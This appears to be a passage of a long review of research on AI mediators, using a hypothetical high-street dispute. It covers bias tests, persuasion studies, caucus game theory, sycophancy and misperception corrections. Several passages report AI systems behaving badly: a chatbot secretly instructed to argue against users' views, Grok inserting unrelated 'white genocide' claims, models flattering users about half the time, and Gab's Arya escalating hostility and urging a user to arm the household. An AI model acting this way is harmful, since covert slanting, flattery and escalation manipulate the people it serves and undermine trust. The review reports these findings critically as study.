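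Failure rates ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 percent for Grok 4, both American models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 26 percent of the time, so a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its behaviour on this test.

Failures became much more common when users asked for balance. One user asked for a summary of the Srebrenica genocide that treated the word "genocide" as an open question, although international courts had ruled that it was genocide. Grok 4 removed the word from the title and presented the legal finding as one perspective among several. Under this kind of pressure, five of the nine configurations failed 80 to 100 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed 7 percent of the time, the same as without pressure.

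These figures are rough. Each percentage for conversations under pressure rests on about 15 of them, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. Kryshtal ran the tests in April 2026, and newer models may do better. The tests also apply a standard from humanitarian work, where a report that blurs responsibility for a massacre is a bad report. A mediator may have a decent reason to leave a disputed word out of a joint text if the victims' representatives agree, but not if only one side asks for the change, as happened in the Srebrenica conversation.

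### What a hidden slant could achieve

Somebody could also bias a mediator on purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

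The hidden campaign moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

This result is much less reassuring for mediation, because a mediator can address the disputed issue directly, without waiting for a related topic such as the high street to come up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention. The rest saw passing remarks, typically 54 words long, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

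An earlier trial on the same platform is a better guide. Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health and to give the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, compared with 0.034 for the eight-week campaign and 0.36 for the open conversation. The topics differ, so the comparison is loose, but a hidden slant on an assigned topic moved views about half as much as open persuasion. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

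Users may not notice the slant in time. People in the eight-week campaign were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, yet they trusted it as much as everyone else did. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Those the AI misled reported more trust in AI than those it corrected. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, so at least one safeguard is easy to add.

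*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is when it has somebody's full attention, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It also increased donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

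The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Length limits would therefore be sensible for a mediator, though an AI that argues as well as a trained debater can still do damage. Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so they were little help in catching errors.

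The two studies are compatible. Velez and colleagues show that a company would struggle to shift public opinion by slipping remarks into everyday chats. Hackenburg and colleagues show how much a model can shift opinion in a sustained conversation, and mediation is a sustained conversation. Neither study measured how a mediator can influence a dispute without arguing, such as by choosing which offer to pass on first or which complaint to leave out.

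### Accepting a machine in the middle

People can like an AI mediator's work without being willing to use one in their own dispute. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 people a quarrel over an online purchase, with one intervention by GPT-4 and one by a novice human. The raters didn't know which was which, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. The result is encouraging about the quality of the message, but it doesn't measure trust in a machine, and the raters had no money or pride at stake.

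Telling people they are dealing with an AI can change how they behave. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone chatted with a language model about matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some thought their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They saw little point in arguing with something whose mind they couldn't change.

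Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to the opposing side, and less hostile to it, when they thought an AI had written its message. A simple label may have less effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive they were. The two results may be compatible, since a reader can't argue back at a written message whoever wrote it.

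People should still be told that their mediator is a machine, because they will have good reason to feel cheated if they find out later. But knowing this may not make them more careful. A shopkeeper who thinks it is pointless to argue with a computer may not object to a bad summary of her position, even though mediation depends on such objections. The system should therefore ask each side to correct its summaries, and visibly change them when somebody does.

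### Terms to settle before the first message

In the high street dispute, neither the residents nor the shopkeepers should control the mediator, nor should the council if it wants the closure. Hiring a technology company to run it doesn't remove the risk of bias. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A subtler change would have been harder to spot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides have equal access to powerful AI, its supplier can tilt a contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A joint committee could hold the contract and require both sides to agree before anyone changes the model or its instructions.

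Both sides should be able to read the mediator's instructions, including what it is set to maximise. They should also be able to test it, because training can give a model a slant that doesn't appear in its instructions. They could give it the same dispute twice with the names swapped, so that the residents make the shopkeepers' demands and vice versa, and check whether the advice on each demand changes.

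Before the talks begin, the parties can ask the system the same factual questions in each side's language and compare the answers. Where the answers differ, the parties need to either agree on a source or record their disagreement. Someone from each side who reads both languages should check the translations, and both sides should review any joint text before it goes out.

Access to data is harder to settle. The parties may bluff the mediator too, so it needs independent information, such as traffic counts or shop takings, and both sides should see that information. Anything a side tells the mediator in confidence needs separate rules.

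A named person, acceptable to both sides, should be in charge and able to stop the system at once. That person can't usefully check hundreds of long messages a day, which is another reason to keep them short. They should check warnings about what the other side will do especially carefully, because those are the messages the parties have most reason to doubt, according to Kydd.

Finally, either side must be able to leave at any time without the system or its owner blaming it, and this right should last for a while after the talks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the head of the shopkeepers' association signs because the AI was persuasive that afternoon, the conviction may fade before the first car-free Saturday. A few weeks' delay and a vote by members who never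 spoke to the mediator would show whether the deal has support without the mediator's influence.

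## Hearing each side in private

The head of the shopkeepers' association may know that most of her members could live with a closure on Sundays, when half the shops are shut anyway. She won't say so in front of the residents, because they would treat Sundays as settled and start arguing about Saturdays. She might say it in a caucus, a private talk between the mediator and one party. When the mediator travels between the parties, diplomats call it shuttle diplomacy, which Henry Kissinger made popular with his trips around the Middle East in the early 1970s. The Habermas Machine also works by caucus, taking each person's opinion separately.

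Her admission is safe only if the mediator keeps it from the residents, but she gains nothing by making it unless the mediator uses it. The mediator can do both by letting the admission influence what it proposes, while making sure the residents can't infer from the proposal what she said.

### Using a secret without revealing it

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, modelled how many wars a mediator can prevent by hearing each side in private. Their mediator has no money, no force and no information except what the parties tell it. Each party is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. After hearing both, the mediator either proposes a division of what is in dispute, which each side may refuse, or gives up, in which case they fight. Hörner and colleagues prove that this mediator can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to enforce decisions.

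Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) built a game on this model in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. Two players have 100 points to divide, but if they fight, only 70 remain. Equally matched players then get 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one takes all 70. If each player has a 50 percent chance of being strong, a strong player who knows nothing about her opponent expects 52.5 points from fighting, halfway between 35 and 70, so she would turn down an even split of 50.

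The mediator privately asks both players how strong they are and follows a rule that everybody knows:

| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in the strong player's favour five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise gives up |

If everyone tells the truth and accepts the proposals, the only fights are between strong players whom the mediator has given up on. Those fights occur in one dispute in eight, so 87.5 percent of disputes end peacefully.

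A strong player accepts 50 because she can't tell whom she is facing. Of 16 strong players, for example, eight meet another strong player, and four of those eight hear "50–50". The other eight meet a weak player, and three of them hear it. Of the seven who hear "50–50", four would get 35 by fighting and three would get 70. The average is 50, so they have no reason to refuse. A strong player who knew her opponent was weak would fight.

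The risk that the mediator will give up discourages weak players from lying about their strength. A weak player who admits to being weak averages 43.75 points. One who claims to be strong gets more from weak opponents but nothing when the opponent is strong and the mediator gives up, so he also averages 43.75. If the mediator never gave up, lying would earn him 56.25. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who can't commit to giving up may do no better than direct talks.

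With these payoffs, a mediator whose proposals always revealed the opponent's report could secure peace at most 80 percent of the time, so concealment adds 7.5 percentage points. Concealment helps only if each player's chance of being strong is between 40 and about 57 percent. Above that range, strong players would accept an even split anyway, because their opponent would probably be strong too. Below it, the parties could in theory do just as well by talking directly.

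### More honesty, no more peace

Casella and colleagues ran the game with 144 people, most of them undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each session the players spent 20 rounds talking directly to each other, 20 with a computer as mediator and 20 with a fellow student as mediator. The computer followed the best possible rule, which stayed on a screen in front of everyone, and did not use a language model. Players had a 50 percent chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half, so the computer used a different rule for each half.

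| Chance of being strong | Who carried the messages | Weak players who admitted it | Rounds ending in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Nobody (direct talks) | 31% | 57% |
| 1 in 2 | Student | 38% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | Computer | 57% | 55% |
| 1 in 3 | Nobody (direct talks) | 30% | 49% |
| 1 in 3 | Student | 49% | 40% |
| 1 in 3 | Computer | 64% | 46% |

Privacy made people more honest, as the theory predicts. Weak players were about twice as likely to admit it to the computer as to an opponent. But computer mediation led to peace no more often than direct talks did, and far less often than the theoretical maximums of 87.5 and 78 percent. The student mediators, who had no training and no announced rule, did worse than either.

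In the sessions with even odds, many weak players still lied, so the computer gave up more often than it would have with honest players. Strong players who had told the truth also refused more than a third of the even splits they were offered.

Small lies can cause those refusals. Under the rule, a strong player offered an even split expects exactly 50 points from either accepting or fighting. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, slightly more of the even splits involve a weak opponent, so fighting yields 50.3 points on average. A strong player who wants as many points as possible should then refuse every even split to gain 0.3 points. If all strong players do that, the peace rate falls from 87.5 percent to about 53 percent.

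Refusing can make sense even when everybody is honest. If a strong player expects other strong players to refuse, her own acceptance matters only against weak opponents, whom she would rather fight.

The students only partly followed this logic. Strong players accepted nearly 60 percent of the even splits, and 93 percent of them earned within 5 percent of what the best strategy would have brought. They played sensibly, but choices that barely reduced their earnings led to many more fights.

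Concealment can't be the whole problem, because the rule for the one-in-three sessions conceals nothing and also failed to produce more peace. Strong players in those sessions often claimed to be weak and then rejected the computer's proposal. They lost nothing by doing this, since honesty would have earned them the same.

Casella and colleagues suggest adjusting the rule so that accepting is clearly better than fighting even if a few people lie. In theory such a rule prevents fewer fights, and they did not test one. It still seems better for a real mediator, who has to expect some lies. Their players were strangers who changed partners every round, so they had less reason to protect a reputation than a shopkeeper who will need the mediator again next year.

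### Secrets that a go-between can't use

In this game the secret is strength, which affects what both sides would get from a fight. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) find that a go-between adds nothing when the secret is instead how much a side would suffer from fighting.

In a version of their example, countries A and B dispute land worth 100. A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost it 10. The war would cost B either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only B knows which. Fighting is therefore worth 30 to A, and either 50 or 10 to B. A can demand 50, which B will always accept, or 90, which B will accept only if war would cost it 50. Demanding 90 brings A an average of 60, more than the certain 50, so A demands 90 and runs a 50 percent risk of war.

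Suppose B dreads war and admits it to a mediator. If the mediator passes this on, B gets 10. If B instead pretends to be ready for war and the mediator passes that on, B gets 50. So B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. Concealing B's dread doesn't help either, because A's prospects in a war don't depend on how much B would suffer. In the laboratory game, by contrast, doubt about the opponent's strength could keep a strong player from fighting.

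Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds however many times the mediator goes back and forth and whatever its bias, as long as each side can always choose war over a settlement and the mediator knows only what the parties tell it. Kydd's biased mediator falls outside this result because it has its own evidence. Robert Gates also had his own evidence when the United States sent him to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He showed both governments American intelligence and war-game results suggesting that neither would gain from a war.

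The historical evidence partly supports this. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 crises, mostly from 1945 to the mid-1980s, and found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite Savun, who put the predicted chance of success at 1.4 percent for mediators with no independent information and 39.7 percent for those with a lot. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances, which also give a mediator leverage, so leverage may explain part of the difference.

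So in the high street dispute, a caucus may help if the shopkeepers are hiding how strong their legal case is, but it will probably help less if they are hiding how badly they want the dispute to end.

All of these models assume that the parties know what they want. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) drops that assumption. Its mediator goes back and forth between the parties, helping each gradually discover what a settlement would be worth to it, and proposes terms along the way. In this model, the process always leads to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. A language model could plausibly help with this kind of caucus, because the work is largely asking questions.

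### Preparing for a quarrel between roommates

Mediators often skip the private preparation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent held no substantive talks before the first session in civil cases, and 61 percent held none in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a system to do this preparation, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One component talks to the user, another estimates what the user cares about, a third checks each message before it goes out, and a fourth writes a one-page report for the human mediator who will run the joint session.

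In their first study, 38 students imagined sharing a home with two fictional roommates who disagreed with them about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. Neither the part of the AI that talked to the students nor the part that estimated the students' priorities had access to the fictional roommates' preferences.

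On a five-point scale, students' trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Their confidence that everybody would get a good outcome rose by about the same amount in both groups. The AI estimated the students' answers about their priorities and attitudes more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 points compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. Neither the AI nor the human mediators made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates, which is a major purpose of such talks.

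The AI also affirmed people more often than the human mediators did, in 36.6 percent of its messages compared with 18.9 percent of theirs. On average, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, by 0.20 points, and less important after talking to a human, by 0.36 points. The AI group may have become more committed to their positions, though with about 20 people in each group the difference could be chance. The checking component had rejected only 2.6 percent of messages, probably because each affirmation looked harmless by itself.

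In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. Affirmation fell to 16.8 percent. The students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator did not, so people may like a mediator less when it flatters them less. They report no ratings of issue importance for this study, so it doesn't show whether less praise made the students more flexible.

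No students in either study went on to negotiate, and both studies measured the benefits only with questionnaires given straight afterwards. Bergen and Kraus also instructed the system not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, but to say so if asked.

### Telling both sides they are right

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the main danger of an AI caucus. If the mediator accepts a one-sided story in private, nobody from the other side is there to object, as they could in a joint meeting.

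*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models flatter people and how this affects them. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less.

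In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour, a 10 percent drop, compared with 21 and 28 percent in the imagined disputes.

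These figures probably overstate the effect of flattery by itself. In the preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the comparison chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compares flattery with scolding rather than with a neutral response, and some of the gap may come from people softening after a scolding. It also measured people's intentions, not whether they apologised.

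The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. People trusted it more and were keener to use it again, so an operator that relied on user ratings would reward flattery. In one of the imagined disputes, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A mediator presents itself as objective, so its flattery may do more damage than a friend's.

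Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute of their own with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning about sycophancy, and others saw one that also described its harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it influenced them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which covers five studies with 3,075 people, adds a reason to worry about the joint meeting that follows a caucus. If a chatbot has just agreed with everything a shopkeeper said, talking to a resident who disagrees will feel harder by comparison.

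None of these experiments had a model flatter both sides of the same dispute. If a model did this, the shopkeepers and the residents would probably each arrive believing that the mediator agreed with them, and both would feel betrayed by its first balanced proposal.

Complaints about groups carry higher stakes because they target a whole category of people. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. Two analysts posed as users with antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant views and held 180 conversations of up to ten exchanges with ten chatbots. Arya, from the fringe platform Gab, validated or escalated the hostility in 162 of its 180 replies, compared with about one in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots. Arya told one user worried about migrant crime to arm the household.

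The average risk score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, so a safety test that stops after one reply would miss part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation. The test didn't measure how the replies affected the people who read them, and the users were pretending. Still, the models differed a great deal in how they handled these conversations, so whoever picks one for a mediator should test it in long conversations with angry people.

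### Asking without agreeing

A mediator can acknowledge a complaint without ruling on it. Suppose a shopkeeper says that the residents laughed at him at the last public meeting because they want the shops gone. The mediator could acknowledge how he felt and ask what happened by replying, "That sounds humiliating. What had you just said?" By saying "You have every right to be furious," the mediator would accept his whole account. A mediator can also take his side with a question, such as "Why do you think they treat you so badly?", which assumes that they do.

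Bergen and Kraus's revised instructions point to some useful habits, such as asking one question at a time, not accepting vague answers and not suggesting solutions. In the high street dispute, the mediator might ask the shopkeeper:

- What would you lose in the first month of a closure, and how did you arrive at that figure?
- If you could keep either morning deliveries or afternoon parking, which would you choose?
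- How would one of the residents describe that meeting?
- What will you do if there is no agreement by the summer?

The answers help the mediator look for terms both sides could accept. For example, a shopkeeper who cares mostly about deliveries can accept a closure that starts at eleven, whatever he thinks of the residents.

People seem to benefit from being heard even when the listener disagrees with them. *Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) reports two experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel in which 1,035 Americans discussed a strongly held political view with a chatbot that disagreed with them. Those whose chatbot acknowledged their view, paraphrased it and asked questions became less extreme, less hostile to their opponents and more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. An AI mediator shouldn't argue against each party's position as this chatbot did, but it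 can listen in the same way.

Before the talk ends, the party should decide whether the mediator may pass on each thing it has said, use it only to shape proposals, or not use it at all. By default, the mediator should pass on nothing. The mediator's notes also need protection. Bergen and Kraus's system, for example, writes a report listing which points a person won't give up and where that person is flexible, information an opponent could use. The conversations with the two sides should run separately, so that neither side can get the mediator to reveal what the other said. The parties should also know whether the company running the model keeps a copy of their conversations.

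If the head of the shopkeepers' association lets the mediator use her point about Sundays but not reveal it, the mediator might propose a trial closure on Sundays and one weekday evening. The residents can't tell which day she had already conceded, as long as the mediator would sometimes have made the same proposal without her admission.

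## Correcting what each side believes about the other

After the private talks, the mediator may notice that the shopkeepers think most residents would be glad to see the small shops go, although hardly any residents have said anything like that. The mediator could tell the shopkeepers so. Psychologists have tested this sort of correction on thousands of people, mostly Americans thinking about the other political party. It often improves what people say about their opponents, but a little doubt can undo that effect, and the evidence is mixed on whether it makes anyone less willing to do harm.

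### How far off the guesses are

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, studied 4,282 people. In their main experiments, Democrats and Republicans read about one party changing a rule at the other's expense, for instance by making a governor from the other party disclose tax returns. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and guessed how much the other side would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it and said how much they disliked it. Members of both parties guessed far too high, by about the same amount. Participants also guessed too high when the text mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B", so the mere idea of rival parties seems to be enough to cause the error.

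People did not show this bias when a party did something that helped its rival; they guessed the rival's reaction about right. In scenarios about men and women, such as opening a single-sex school choir to everyone, women overestimated how much men would object. Men's guesses about women were not significantly too high, because the women did object more. A mediator therefore has to ask both sides the same question before correcting either, since a side that seems to exaggerate the other's objections may be right.

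The pattern also appears outside America. Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries and found broadly similar results. Guvensoy (2025) studied Black and white Britons, Turks and Kurds, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, whose conflicts are closer to the disputes that mediators handle. People in all six groups tended to overestimate how badly the other side viewed them.

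Each side's errors about the other can be large. Moore-Berg and colleagues found in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (2020) that Democrats and Republicans thought the other party was about twice as prejudiced against them as it was. Guesses about support for violence are further off. According to More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States*, 3.5 percent of Democrats and 2.4 percent of Republicans supported someone who threw rocks at an opposing protester, but roughly four in ten people in each party believed the other side would.

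Only the first of these is strictly a meta-perception, since the second is a belief about what the other side would do. Either can lead both sides to escalate, because people who expect an attack are more willing to support one by their own side.

People usually have some reason for what they believe about the other side. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (2022) suggests that people infer a whole party's values from what its leaders and a few of its members do. A Democrat who watched Republicans storm the US Capitol in 2021 had evidence about those Republicans, but not about the average Republican. Similarly, a shopkeeper who was laughed at in a public meeting may not be persuaded by a percentage about the other side's views until somebody also explains why people laughed.

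### A correction and its rivals

Researchers usually correct people's beliefs about the other side by asking them to guess what that side thinks, then showing them its actual survey answers. Lees and Cikara found that this made people less likely to believe their opponents were being deliberately obstructive, with the biggest change among those who had been most wrong. Ruggeri and colleagues got a similar result across countries.

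Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, found that people overestimated the other party's support for violence by 245 to 442 percent. Seeing the true figures cut people's own support by 29 to 44 percent. Druckman, a member of that team, then tested whether this effect would last if people were given a reason to doubt the correction. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (2023), he gave some people the correction alone and others the correction with such a reason. The scores below, from 1,384 Democrats and Republicans, run from 0 to 100.

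| What people saw before giving their own views | Support for partisan violence | Support for undemocratic acts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction, plus a warning that polls can be wrong | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction, plus evidence of the other side's bad conduct | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The correction alone cut support for violence by 40 percent, though that was only six points because most people's support was low to begin with. A short paragraph about how badly the polls had done in 2020 removed almost all of the effect. The evidence of bad conduct removed nearly as much, although a small drop in support for undemocratic acts remained.

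In a real dispute, someone always has a reason to write that paragraph. Druckman points out that politicians gain from making the other side look dangerous. On the high street, a shopkeeper leading the campaign against the closure could say that only residents with spare time answer surveys.

Mediators often deal with leaders, who may respond differently from the public. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, surveyed 534 state legislators. On average, the legislators estimated support for undemocratic practices among the other party's voters at 48 out of 100, when the public's true score was 26. Learning the true score lowered the legislators' own support for these practices from 11.3 to 7.8. Their dislike of the other party fell by about five points, just short of statistical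 significance, and their support for violence didn't change significantly. They already supported violence less than the public did, so their support may have had little room to fall. Only 7.8 percent of the legislators invited took part, and those with the strongest views may have declined.

The most discouraging evidence comes from Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. They tracked 9,810 people and found that beliefs about the other party fluctuated widely over time. They infer that people hold these beliefs too loosely for them to cause much hostility, and that ordinary fluctuation would outweigh the effect of most corrections within a month. In new experiments with 2,846 Americans, they changed what people believed about the other party, but this had no consistent effect on animosity or on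 support for violence or undemocratic practices. Their review of 67 earlier statistical tests also found only weak evidence that corrections work.

A correction can work in the minutes after people see it, at least when nobody disputes it. It is less clear whether the pessimism about lasting effects applies to other conflicts. An American who seldom thinks about the other party may well give a different answer about it each month. People in Northern Ireland have often held their beliefs about the other community for decades, so those beliefs may be steadier. If so, they would be harder to correct, but correcting them might matter more.

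A mediator can also correct what people believe about their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* (2024) describes three studies by You and Lee, who found that Americans overestimate how much their own party wants them to hate the other party. Correcting this belief lowered both dislike of the other party and support for partisan violence. If each shopkeeper thinks the other shopkeepers loathe the residents, a private poll of their association might do more than any message about what the residents think. The poll would also be harder to dismiss as the residents' propaganda.

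### Talking to a simulated opponent

A chatbot can respond when a shopkeeper doubts a survey result, which might help with the kind of doubts that made Druckman's correction fail. But the AI experiments below tested chatbots that spoke as opponents or argued against people's views, mostly without presenting survey results about the other side.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, because most political conversation is like that.

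Beforehand, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them narrowed this gap by 5.3 points relative to the comparison group, mostly by warming them to the other party. It also reduced the 49.5-point gap they perceived between the two parties on the issue by 9.6 points. Their own opinions on the issue didn't change.

A chatbot that disagreed with participants from its own party also narrowed the gap in warmth, by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own side. A mediator shouldn't count this as progress. If the shopkeepers come to think less of their own association, the gap shrinks, but the association's leader will find it harder to persuade the members to accept a deal.

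An opponent who disagreed seemed to help about as much, with a drop of 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. People already expect opponents to disagree with them, so disagreement gives them little reason to change their view of the other side.

When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, almost all the differences had disappeared. Unhelpfully, people who had met a dissenter from their own party still saw that party as further from their own position. People had also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have more of them.

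The smaller perceived gap isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Kim and colleagues chose the chatbot's position at random, so it could agree with a participant even on an issue where hardly anybody in the other party did. That was reasonable in an experiment on how expectations work, but a mediator that told the shopkeepers about an invented resident who agreed with them would be deceiving them. It could instead look for a real resident who opposes the closure and ask permission to pass on their views.

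### Manner, side and message

The way a chatbot disagrees affects how people feel about human opponents. In the experiments in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), one group talked to a chatbot that listened to them, another talked to one that argued bluntly, and a third chatted pleasantly about firefighters. Compared with the firefighter chat, the listening and blunt chatbots moderated people's opinions by almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. But only the listening chatbot improved feelings about people who disagreed, by 0.23 or 0.31 standard deviations depending on the measure.

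On one of those measures, the blunt chatbot left people 0.55 standard deviations colder than the listening one did, and also colder than the chat about firefighters did. A system can therefore bring people's positions closer while making them like each other less.

Politeness alone may not be enough to warm people towards their opponents. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot acknowledged their views but asked no questions did not feel significantly warmer towards opponents than the firefighter group did. People also answered the receptive chatbots in a more open style, but this didn't carry over when Hruschka and Appel asked them to reply to another participant on a different subject. That result doesn't support a mediator's hope that good manners in a private chat will last into the joint meeting. Hruschka and Appel took all their measurements straight after the chat.

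It also matters which side the person argues. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 people argue with an AI, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Some defended their own view and others had to play devil's advocate. Playing devil's advocate worked worse, though the researchers had expected it to work better, as it does in classrooms.

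People who defended their own view while the AI argued the opposing one showed the larger drop in affective polarization, by 0.21 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who defended their own view in an essay, without the AI, was just short of statistical significance. People who played devil's advocate with the AI had no advantage over those who did so in an essay, and during the task they understood the other side's perspective less well. They did better in a cooperative discussion than in a debate. The AI conversations showed no overall advantage over the essays on affective polarization, but with so few essay writers, only a fairly large one would have been detectable.

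People who defended their own view against the AI became less hostile to their opponents, but they ended up supporting democratic norms less than the essay writers did, by 0.35 standard deviations. Reducing hostility doesn't guarantee stronger support for democratic norms, so a mediator needs to measure both.

### Moving people to the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) built a chatbot to change people's opinions directly. For the first experiment, Walter recruited 811 Americans who wanted the United States to give Ukraine either more or less support than it was giving. GPT-4o had six minutes to try to move each person towards keeping support at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

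It moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than a comparison chatbot did, and the gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15 percent. About 29 days later, 70 percent of participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey, and the effect was still significant. The comparison chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so part of the 0.39-point difference may come from those instructions.

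The participants who moved said they could better understand people with different opinions, but they felt no warmer towards them and were no more likely to think that they shared the same moral values.

The AI wasn't clearly better at delivering arguments, either. In a second experiment, about immigration, Walter had the same arguments delivered by GPT-4o, by people who would earn a dollar for changing their partner's mind, or as plain text. The three methods didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's minds. Participants enjoyed the AI conversation more, but plain text has an advantage in mediation because both sides can check every word beforehand.

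A chatbot like this would also be a poor mediator because the midpoint depends on where the two sides start. If the residents ask for a closure seven days a week and the shopkeepers offer none, a system that pushes everybody towards the midpoint would push them towards three and a half days. If the residents had asked for four days, it would push them towards two. Both sides would soon learn to open with extreme demands.

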